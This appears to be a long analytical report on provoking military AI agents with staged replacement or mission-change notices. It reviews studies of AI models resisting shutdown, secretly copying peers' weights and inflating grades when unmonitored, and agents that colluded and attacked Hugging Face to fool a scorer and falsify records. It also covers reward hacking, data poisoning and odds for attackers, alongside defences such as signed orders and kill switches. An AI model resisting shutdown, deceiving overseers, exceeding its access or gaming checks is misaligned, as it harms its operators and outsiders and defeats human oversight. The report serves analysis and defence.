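An agent that believes a staged notice may carry on with its work. If it reacts, it may resist its replacement, disobey what it believes is its new mission, or harm people or its own side. Discussions of the stress tests often don't distinguish between these responses, but only harm reliably helps an enemy.

Because the notice is false, the other two may do an army very little harm. If headquarters never planned to replace an agent, the agent has no real replacement to resist. It might still disable its own off switch, and the army would find out only when it next needed the switch. If headquarters never changed the mission, an agent that rejects the supposed change keeps following its real orders. An agent that accepts the change could do more damage, but it would be acting out of obedience, as in ordinary deception.

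The published tests measure different responses. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test counted attempts to harm a person in order to avoid replacement, and its leak test counted harm to the model's own company after a change of direction. Saebo and colleagues counted disobedience by coding agents, while Biyani and colleagues counted failures to stop work on request, which need not harm anyone.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

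*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the largest study of resistance to shutdown, measured only resistance. It ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Each model was given maths problems to solve and was told partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems.

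Resistance to shutdown varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a philosopher's critique of arguments for catastrophic AI risk, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. A request in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interrupted its work left its rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the request was explicitly given priority over every other instruction.

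Models were also consistently less likely to obey the request not to interfere when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. Across all versions that explicitly told models not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance was 97%. An army would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt, so it would need to test the rule there.

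In early versions of the experiment, in 2025, the researchers also told models that they would never run again after the shutdown. Every model they tested this way resisted substantially more often. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, so the increase may not have been a reaction to the threat itself.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, found that models did not resist shutdown once the instructions were clear. They ran a similar test at Google DeepMind and counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of episodes without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% when the user had asked it to comply. When the user made clear that shutting down took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 episodes. It also complied every time when it read that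 it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's most useful comparison, the shutdown came after the model had handed in its answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original, vaguer instructions. This suggests that the models had resisted because their task was unfinished, and that being switched off mattered little. Gemini's written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, in 33% of its failures without advance warning and 89% with it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they think this test is too noisy to detect one.

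A reader of their post objected that the model might still see staying switched on as useful and comply only because the instruction outweighed that reasoning. The reader argued that an instruction not to block a shutdown wouldn't stop the model from doing something else it had worked out for itself, such as reporting its users to the government. This is a serious problem for an army, because it can easily forbid resistance to shutdown but can't list every other act that a false notice might prompt.

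Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task in which the models could do no significant harm, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the misbehaviour. These objections also weaken the experiment as evidence for provocation. Continuing a maths test is very different from leaking a file, and most of the models would probably obey a clear order to let a successor replace them.

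### Models that protected other models

News about what will happen to someone else has had stronger effects. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes the experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. The published version covers eight models, one more than the original release, and all eight protected other models.

The model under test was given one of two tasks. In one, it graded another model's work, which was too poor to deserve a pass. In the other, it sorted files on a server that was about to close, and following its instructions meant leaving the other model's weights behind. It could also read a record of how well it had worked with the other model.

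Gemini 3 Pro went furthest, copying the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, according to Kahn. Some models inflated grades only when they thought nobody was monitoring them. Models protected even those that had been uncooperative, though less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied the weights when the researchers ran it in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to build real agents.

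*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a smaller study, supports the finding that models protect themselves more when another model is present. When GPT-4o knew of a peer, the rate at which it acted to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%. At least one of the four models tested complied fully.

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggested that the experiment's design might have produced the result, and that the models might have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. The paper itself lists role-play and an overly broad idea of harm among the possible explanations. Whichever explanation is correct, an attacker could exploit the behaviour if it also appears in real work.

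An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran its unchanged test on Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had altered the model without renaming it. An attacker who rehearsed on a commercial model could likewise get different results a few months later.

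The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job if the grade was low. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. Loyalty among machines therefore probably doesn't explain the behavior, and news about people might work as well as news about agents. For example, an agent that grades the readiness of army units might inflate a score after reading that a commander it had worked well with would be dismissed for a low one. The army would then deploy a weak unit, believing it was ready.

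These experiments come closer to provocation than the maths tests do. The agent learns something from a document and, without being told to misbehave, deceives its own operator, often knowingly. In the replication, Kimi K2.5's reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified the choice in 99% of the cases where it misbehaved. But the harm was mostly a false grade or a forbidden copy, made to spare someone else, and none of the models had to help an enemy to do this.

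### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most serious harm on record came from agents that nobody appears to have threatened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended.

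OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the string, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check.

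About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find records from other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR found that they understood the attack to be unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought the information would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes that agent's conclusion that another agent's activity was malicious.

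Some agents acted against their own preservation by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Recruiters among them looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

The agents harmed OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, an outsider. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal software stores, and OpenAI reports that they compromised more of its systems after the period METR examined. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% managed it in some places. METR saw only small tests of falsification, and the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

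METR's account has gaps. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing such restrictive terms. METR's remit also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

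The agents' false belief about the scorer made an apparently easy task look almost impossible. It gave them no grievance against OpenAI and no reason to fear for themselves.

Other agents' behaviour may explain much of the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their work, and Vaid measured how often they cheated to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

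Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

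Vaid's agents faced no threat and read no news about their future. An opponent who could write to a team's shared record might therefore do more with a false example of success than with a staged notice. Menon and colleagues found something similar when newer models inherited a record of another model's drifting decisions. But cheating on a check is easier to spread than disloyalty, since an agent that copies a shortcut may think the team accepts it.

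### Whether a hard task does more than a threat

Much of this evidence suggests that agents do harm more readily to finish a task than to save themselves. Models that resisted shutdown partway through their maths accepted it once they had finished. The Hugging Face attackers sacrificed their own results. DeepMind found that Gemini models almost stopped scheming when prompts no longer stressed the goal. The recklessness of the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests also fits this pattern.

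Some evidence suggests the danger is real. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, many models blackmailed an executive even when they had no assigned goal and their successor would do the same job. Threats also sharply raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's misconduct in Zhang and colleagues' office scenarios. The reaction to being told "you will never run again" also remains unexplained, though it disappeared in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version with clear instructions.

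The two causes also lead to different kinds of harm. An agent with a hard task typically cheats, breaks a boundary or damages whatever is in its way. Blackmail and deliberate leaks have come mostly from tests in which the model read that people intended to replace it or abandon its goal. A direct comparison would vary both the difficulty of the task and the threat to the agent in the same scenario, then count the same harmful acts. No published study appears to have done this, so ranking the two causes involves some guesswork.

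If the task does matter more than the threat of replacement, false news that a project will close would give an agent more reason to act than a staged replacement notice, because closure threatens the work. Even false news may be unnecessary, since an enemy already makes an army's tasks hard by fighting well.

Suppose a logistics agent has orders to get fuel to a forward base by dawn, and the enemy has cut every safe road. The agent might mark an unchecked road as clear so that its plan passes the headquarters' automatic review. The convoy would then drive into danger because of a false report from its own side. The enemy would not have needed to forge anything or know which model the agent ran on.

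However, an army is more likely to find this fault before a war. Hard and impossible tasks come up in ordinary exercises, so an agent that falsifies reports under pressure will probably do it in front of its own trainers at some point. But a reaction to one particular kind of false news might stay hidden until an opponent found it.

### How often agents cheat, and which models armies use

How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and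 didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and Google's models alone cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%. Open models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

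A model that scores low on one test for cheating may still cheat in other settings. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models checked by Britain's AI Security Institute, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in its hacking tests without being prompted to. The institute counted any action outside the permitted scope or against the rules as cheating. When it asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so its figures are minimum estimates.

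Gray Swan's rates also don't measure how easily false news would provoke a model. They are closer to the background rate of misconduct, which occurs without any provocation by an attacker. A model that hardly ever cheats could in principle still react strongly to one particular kind of news, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when its labels would affect how future models behaved.

For an army, the figures are mainly useful for choosing a model. The US Department of War launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and soon announced that it would add Grok. The models with the highest rates in the table come from those two families, but the department does not appear to publish which version each of its agents uses. Its policy is to adopt new models within 30 days of release, so the versions in use will keep changing. A new model could be much safer or much less safe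 than the one it replaces, and 30 days leaves little time to test it.

An American planner looking at Chinese agents would face the reverse situation. If China's forces rely on open models from domestic companies, anyone can download the original models and study how often they misbehave and what triggers it. But the military versions may have had extra training that changes how they behave.

### What military simulations have covered

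The best-known simulations of language models in military roles, the escalation studies that Panter discusses, recorded whether models chose force against an enemy in a crisis. These studies measured a danger that armies should worry about, but they didn't measure disloyalty, because a model that launches an unwise strike may be following its orders too eagerly. They also can't show whether news of a replacement or a changed mission would have altered the models' decisions.

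The hacking tests resemble one branch of military work more closely, because agents in ExploitGym and the AI Security Institute's tests search for weaknesses and break into systems, much as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would. The results show that such agents can leave their assigned targets and attack someone else. But the agents were trying to pass a test, had no rules of engagement or officer to consult, and faced no opponent planting false news about their future.

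The gap that CNAS noted in research on military settings remains. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown a staged notice to an agent with realistic military orders, tools and superiors, then compared its behaviour with that of an identical agent that had not read the notice. Researchers have also published little about models that armed forces have retrained for their own use. Retraining could make an agent more obedient when it reads such a notice, or it could weaken the commercial safety training that now makes some models refuse to do harm.

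## Whether the attacker could steer the harm, and whether the law allows it

Because the agent picks the act, even an expensive provocation might do the attacker little good.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker plants staged notices for an army's agents, and each notice has a 30% chance of reaching its agent. An agent that reads the notice believes it half the time. Of the agents that believe it, 2% respond with harm, and a fifth of those harmful acts help the attacker. All four figures are invented. The chance of success against one agent is then:

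0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,700, which is too low to plan an operation around. But if the army runs 1,000 agents and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1,000 ≈ 0.45

The attacker wouldn't know in advance which agent would act, when, or how, though a 45% chance of one useful betrayal might still seem worth the effort of forging some documents.

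The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, however, because copies of one model tend to react alike. Suppose the 2% means that one model in fifty always responds with harm and the rest never do, and that the whole army runs on a single model. The attacker has about a 98% chance of getting nothing and a 2% chance of around 30 useful acts. If the agents also get the news from one shared memory, so that every agent reads it or none does, the chance of any success falls to 0.6%, but a success would produce around 100 useful acts. The average is 0.6 useful acts in all three cases.

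Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a similar danger with backdoors. An army's systems probably share a base model, so one backdoor could briefly give an adversary control of them all.

Doubling any of the four figures doubles the result, but some have more room to rise than others. Perfect delivery would slightly more than triple the attacker's odds, and perfect belief would only double them. The rate of harm could in principle rise fiftyfold, and it varied enormously between models in Zhang and colleagues' office scenarios. The table changes only this rate and again assumes independent outcomes.

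| Agents that respond with harm after believing the notice | Chance of success against one agent | Chance of at least one success against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.006% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.06% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

An attacker whose estimate for the model is off by a factor of ten could therefore mistake an operation that is almost sure to fail for one that is almost sure to succeed.

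### Compared with decoys, forged orders and injected commands

Nobody appears to have compared these methods directly, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Method | Control over the result | Reuse after discovery | Deniability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy or false report | Fairly high | Good | Low | Low for a false report, high for dummy equipment |
| Forged order | High if the agent obeys | Poor once the army changes its codes or checks | Low | Low to write, high to make authentic |
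| Injected command | High if the agent obeys | Moderate, with new wording | Moderate | Low |
| Staged notice | Low | Poor if the developer retrains the model | High at first | Low to write, but needs research on the model |

Decoys keep some of their value even when the enemy knows they are in use, because a gunner who knows that half the guns on a hillside are dummies still has to work out which half. But once an army learns that false news made its agent leak, the developer might train the reaction out of every copy of the model. Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that this is possible, though such training may leave other triggers in place.

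Unlike a staged notice, a forged order specifies the act, but the more useful the act is to the attacker, the stranger the order looks. Kwik quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's example of a radio message with an order to attack friendly forces, which troops might easily dismiss as a clumsy trick.

The main attraction of a staged notice is deniability, because the harm seems to come from the victim's own system. But the agent's records should also contain the notice, so investigators who ask who wrote it will have a forged document to trace, and the deniability may not last.

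Poisoning, or corrupting the data from which a model learns, gives the attacker more control than provocation and is similarly deniable. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. Conti considers poisoning cheap to carry out and expensive to detect. A poisoned model can also carry a backdoor that lets the attacker decide when it fails. The most reliable way to poison a model is through a compromised engineer on the other side, but Conti also calls this the most difficult and risky way, and provocation doesn't require it.

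### Making the enemy distrust its own agents

An attacker satisfied with any visible betrayal has much better odds. In the worked example, only a fifth of harmful acts helped the attacker. If nearly all did, because each one damaged the army's trust in its agents, the chance of at least one success against 1,000 independent agents would rise from 45% to about 95%.

Kwik makes a related argument about countermeasures that simply cause an AI system to make more mistakes. Causing more mistakes is easier than causing specific ones, but it is of little use to an adversary who wants a particular result. It is very effective, however, at persuading an army to take the system off the battlefield.

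The attacker might benefit even if no agent did any harm. An army that found a staged notice in its files might suspend every agent that had read it, including those that kept working. Conti expects that distrust of targeting software could push an adversary back to slower human decisions or make its commanders hesitate.

The law adds to this pressure. According to Kwik, an army must keep monitoring its AI systems and intervene if enemy interference makes them a danger to civilians. A commander who learned that one armed agent had attacked its own unit would find it hard to justify leaving identical agents in service.

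The attacker gains more if the army relied heavily on its agents. A headquarters that still has experienced planners could work without the agents for a week, while one that has cut its staff might struggle. The army could also switch to another model, or find other faults while checking the agents and end up better protected.

The side running the agents might also accept the risk. Conti warns that some adversaries may keep using compromised systems as long as the systems remain destructive. Hegseth's order to the US Department of War, which put speed ahead of perfect alignment, suggests that American commanders might be slow to withdraw their agents too.

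### When the harm goes beyond the enemy

An agent with weapons or hacking tools may not limit the damage to its own side. The Claude models that broke out of their tests in 2026 attacked companies unconnected to the tests. A provoked military agent could disable a hospital's computers or a neutral country's port. An agent that copies itself from machine to machine, as the US Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE, could spread the damage well beyond the network where it read the notice. A provoked agent could also attack the side that provoked it, which is presumably what its owners built it to do.

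The attacker may be unable to stop any of this, because the news may already be in other agents' notes.

Both sides could also misread what happened. If a provoked agent wipes a command server on its own network, the agent's owners may see a cyberattack and retaliate, and they would be partly right about who caused it. If the agent strikes the attacker's forces instead, and only a small secret unit knows about the staged notice, everyone else on the attacker's side will assume that an enemy commander ordered the strike.

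Deniability makes such mistakes harder to correct, because the attacker can't explain what happened without admitting to the operation. Conti regards an enemy's miscalculation as one of the benefits of poisoning, but miscalculation is dangerous if the enemy has long-range missiles and thinks it is under attack. Conti acknowledges that if a corrupted system kills civilians, its owner may find evidence of interference and blame the United States.

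If the two sides run related models, the victim could also test the notice it found on its own agents, improve it and use it against the attacker's agents. Poisoning carries a similar risk. Conti expects adversaries to develop it too, and considers the United States especially exposed because the country relies on open, commercial and foreign data.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows a great deal of lying. The basic rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts that break no rule of the law of armed conflict and are meant to mislead an adversary or "induce him to act recklessly". The article lists misinformation as an example.

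The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary through perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts much the same distinction.

False news that an agent will be replaced has nothing to do with legal protection, so it looks like an ordinary ruse. Military manuals support this reading. The American land warfare handbook, *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), permits forces to plant false information and send bogus messages, dispatches and newspapers for the enemy to intercept. It also lists provoking friendly fire among enemy troops as a legitimate purpose of a ruse. Britain's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* also allows bogus dispatches and the use of the enemy's words of command.

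Encouraging disloyalty is lawful too. The American handbook permits efforts to make enemy soldiers defect or desert, and the British manual permits efforts to make them rebel or mutiny. If an agent were a soldier, tricking it into betraying its army would therefore generally be allowed. But the American handbook does not permit inciting violations of the law of armed conflict, such as attacks on civilians.

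A false change of mission could more easily count as perfidy. Suppose an agent that controls a base's defences reads a forged announcement of an armistice and stands down. The enemy then walks in and kills the garrison. The British manual treats a false declaration of an armistice as perfidious when it induces troops to lay down their arms, because it makes them believe that the law protects them.

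It is less clear whether this rule applies if the attacker deceived only a machine. On one reading, the agent is an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving it deceives the owner. Kwik prefers the other reading, in which the adversary must be human because a machine only executes its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if an officer had also believed the announcement and approved the stand-down.

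That doubt does not extend to the red cross and other protective emblems. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, conclude that misusing these emblems is unlawful whether it deceives a person, a machine or nobody. A staged notice that displayed the red cross to look trustworthy would therefore be unlawful. Lawyers still disagree about what counts as an emblem online, where an organisation may identify itself by a domain name or a network address.

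The victim's own insignia are more of a problem, because many staged notices would pretend to come from its headquarters. Article 39 forbids the use of enemy flags, emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. The American handbook applies this only to concrete visual objects and so allows enemy codes and passwords. A plain-text message would pass that test. A forged memo with the headquarters' crest is less certain to pass, and the two manuals don't discuss the case.

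### Whether a staged notice can be an attack

A ruse still has to comply with the rules that protect civilians, and the strictest of these apply only to attacks. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must not go ahead if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Other military operations require "constant care" to spare civilians, but don't require weighing the harm against the advantage. Since "attacker" has a legal meaning here, "provoker" is a clearer name for the side that plants the notice, and "owner" for the side that runs the agent.

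Most office agents are easy cases, because Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and leaking a file or delaying a radar programme is not violent. It is harder to judge agents that control weapons, or computer systems whose failure could kill people.

Under the British manual's narrow reading, an act of violence involves the use of armed forces and their weapons, so a forged memo would not qualify, whatever it led to. But that manual dates from 2004, and lawyers have since had to deal with cyberattacks, which, like the memo, consist only of data. Many states now accept that an operation is an attack if the people behind it intend or expect it to cause death, injury or damage.

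The remaining question is who counts as the attacker when the victim's own system does the violence. Kwik compares the available answers, starting with the Oslo Manual, which a group of experts published in 2020. The manual ties responsibility to control, so a hacker who takes over an enemy weapon is responsible for its use for as long as the control lasts. A hacker who only interferes with the weapon takes on an attacker's duties when directing its violence at a chosen target or type of target, or when intending it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hacker foresees indiscriminate violence but does not intend it, the owner remains the attacker, although the hacker may still have breached the duty of care.

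William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, reaches a similar result by comparing some interference to a parry in fencing. A parry turns the violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one, so the defender doesn't become the attacker. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), he still found it difficult to describe mere deflection as an attack, but acknowledged many hard cases between deflecting a weapon and taking complete control of it.

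Kwik would go further and give the interfering side an attacker's duties whenever it can reasonably foresee the harm, even if it doesn't choose the victims. Kwik's main reason is that an owner often can't detect the interference until the damage is done, so civilians may have no effective protection if the interfering side has no duty to take precautions.

A provoker who wants an armed agent to fire on its own side is probably launching an attack under both Kwik's reading and the Oslo Manual's. Kwik notes that even a failed attempt counts as an attack if the intent to cause violence is direct, so the provoker would have to take precautions even if the agent ignored the notice.

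The readings diverge if the provoker wants to cause trouble but doesn't care what kind. The Oslo Manual and Boothby would probably still treat the owner as the attacker, which oddly gives the provoker fewer duties because it has less control. Kwik would ask what the provoker could foresee, which is hard to answer if only a few agents in a hundred react, and Kwik sets no threshold. Kwik argues that harm becomes less foreseeable when a long time passes between the interference and its effect. A notice that sits in an agent's memory for months would therefore be less likely to count as an attack than one timed for a battle.

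If a staged notice sent to an armed agent counts as an attack, it will often be unlawful. Article 51 bans attacks that use a method which "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. Provocation leaves the choice of target to the agent. The provoker might answer that this agent could reach only military targets, perhaps because it was on a warship far out at sea. That defence would be much weaker for an agent guarding convoys through towns. The provoker would also have to weigh the expected civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage, which is hard to claim for an operation with a 1 in 1,700 chance of success.

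If the notice is not an attack, the provoker doesn't have to make that comparison, but some limits still apply. Kwik writes that an adversary may not interfere with a system when the result will obviously be a rampage in a crowded street.

All of this is argument by analogy. Kwik found no treaty rules specifically about countermeasures against AI, and the Oslo Manual doesn't bind states. Kwik's earlier essay, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, pointed out that few people had examined how such countermeasures fit the rules on precautions and perfidy. The existing discussions mostly concern misdirected missiles and fooled image classifiers, and don't cover an agent that turns on its owner because of news it reads.

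### Who answers for civilian deaths

Suppose an agent that controls a convoy's guns reads a staged notice and opens fire in a market. On Kwik's reading, the provoker is responsible for the deaths as an attacker if it could have foreseen them. On the Oslo Manual's reading, the agent's owner probably bears that responsibility, unless the provoker intended such violence.

Kwik imagines a tank crew that obeys a fake radio order to attack friendly forces and also kills several people at a market. Most people would blame the crew, and few would complain that the sender of the fake order had failed to take precautions. A staged notice is similar because the agent also reads a message and makes a choice. But a court can't try an agent as it could a tank crew, so any blame has to fall on people on one side or the other.

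Responsibility for the harm might fall on nobody. A footnote in the British manual states that an attacking commander is not responsible if enemy countermeasures deflect a missile into a civilian object. Under Boothby's idea of a parry, the side that deflects the missile would not bear an attacker's responsibility either. If a court treated provocation as a kind of deflection, each side could blame the other. Kwik warns of this outcome, in which both sides deny being the attacker and civilians suffer the consequences.

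The remaining duties narrow the gap. Under Article 51, one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations to civilians. Owners must also make their systems resistant to interference, though Kwik limits this to interference they can foresee and identify. Researchers have been publishing stress tests of this behaviour since 2025, so an army could hardly claim not to know about the problem, and a provoker would find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

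Proving what happened could be harder than settling the law. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case from NATO's cyber defence centre, a commander has hackers redirect an enemy missile in order to accuse the enemy of a war crime. Civilians die, and an independent investigation can't establish whether more or fewer would have died without the hacking. After a provocation, investigators would also have to determine whether the agent would have misbehaved anyway. If they could show that the provoker meant civilians to die, the provoker would be responsible as an attacker under both Kwik's analysis and the Oslo Manual.

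Damage to a third country raises a separate problem under the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states. Boothby asks which state has broken that rule if one fires a missile and another deflects it onto a neutral neighbour, and whether it matters if either knew where it would land. The same questions would arise if a provoked agent attacked a neutral country's network, and they would be harder to answer because neither side had chosen the target.

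A provoker might also plant its notices before any war begins, when the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply. Conti proposes treating peacetime poisoning as covert action under American law, which requires covert action to have a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti also recommends following the principles that protect civilians even then, as a matter of policy. A notice planted in peacetime could still be in an agent's memory when war begins.

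Individual guilt is just as uncertain. Boothby asks whether the perpetrator is the person who fired the weapon or the one who interfered with its AI, and suggests the answer may depend on the kind of interference. Boothby also doubts whether criminal law can sensibly deal with a case in which one side's AI picks a target and the other side's AI interferes, causing the weapon to hit civilians. The same difficulty would arise if an automated system wrote and planted the staged notices.

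## What this means for the design of military agents

An army could remove one way of provoking its agents by training them to accept replacement. Such an agent has no reason to leak files or sabotage a programme when it reads that a successor is coming. But an enemy could then stop the agent with a forged replacement notice.

| | The notice is real | The notice is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts replacement | It stops and hands over its work | It stops while the army still needs it |
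| The agent resists replacement | The army can't reliably stop it | It may harm its own side |

Accepting a notice of replacement or mission change is the better choice for most agents, because resistance can cause harm whether the notice is real or forged. If a forged notice stops a planning agent, the headquarters loses a few hours until someone asks why the agent has stopped and restarts it, but if the agent resists by leaking a file, nobody can undo the leak.

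An agent that suspects every notice would avoid the false stop, but it might also ignore a lawful order. Most of the models that were hardest to fool in Biyani and colleagues' tests had this fault.

How readily an agent should stop depends on its job. Let p be the chance that an unverified order to stop is false, S the loss from stopping by mistake, and C the loss from carrying on by mistake. Stopping is the better choice when:

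p < C / (C + S)

Suppose that ignoring a genuine order to stop does an agent's owners 10 units of harm. If the agent only does planning, and obeying a forged order would do them 1 unit of harm, it should stop unless the order is more than about 91% likely to be forged. If the agent runs a base's defences, and obeying a forged order would do 100 units of harm, it should stop only when that chance is below about 9%. These figures are invented, and the chance of forgery would not stay fixed, because an enemy whose forged orders work will send more of them.

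Most agents should be easy to stop but hard to redirect, because whoever forges an order to change the mission also chooses the new task.

### Checking orders outside the model

Accepting orders is much less risky if the agent only has to accept those that software has already verified. To sign an order digitally, headquarters uses a secret key to compute a code from the order's text. Software with the matching public key checks the code before the order reaches the model, and the check fails if anyone has changed a word. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, recommends signatures for authorised commands. It also recommends checking that messages are fresh, which would prevent an enemy from recording a genuine stand-down order and successfully reusing it a month later.

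The model shouldn't do the checking itself. When Biyani and colleagues gave agents a way to verify signatures, few of those that kept working used it.

Software can also stop an agent. DefenseScoop reports that the US Army wants the defensive agents in its Project Griffin to have a "master kill switch" that halts pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands they have triggered. Such a switch doesn't need the agent's consent, but the agent has to be unable to disable it, since some models in the peer-preservation tests disabled their own shutdown mechanisms.

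Signatures have limits. ASD warns that attackers can steal keys that an organisation shares among several agents or never changes, and a stolen key would make a forged order completely convincing. Ordinary news also arrives unsigned. An army could tell its agents not to act on unsigned news about their own future, which would protect an obedient agent from false stand-downs. It would do less against provocation, because a provoked agent breaks its instructions.

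### When the link is cut

An agent without a connection can still check the signature on an order if its software carries the public key. But it can't find out whether the private key has been stolen or a newer order has replaced the one it holds, and it can't consult anyone. ASD recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when they are uncertain, but doesn't say what they should do if they can't reach one.

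If the agent stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link, without forging anything. If it carries on, its own side can't call it back. A compromise is to give the agent authority that expires. For example, headquarters might give a logistics agent six hours of authority at a time and renew it with a signed message. If the link fails, the agent keeps working under its last verified orders, takes no irreversible steps, and loses access to its tools when the six hours are up. An enemy could still stop it, but would have to keep the link down for up to six hours.

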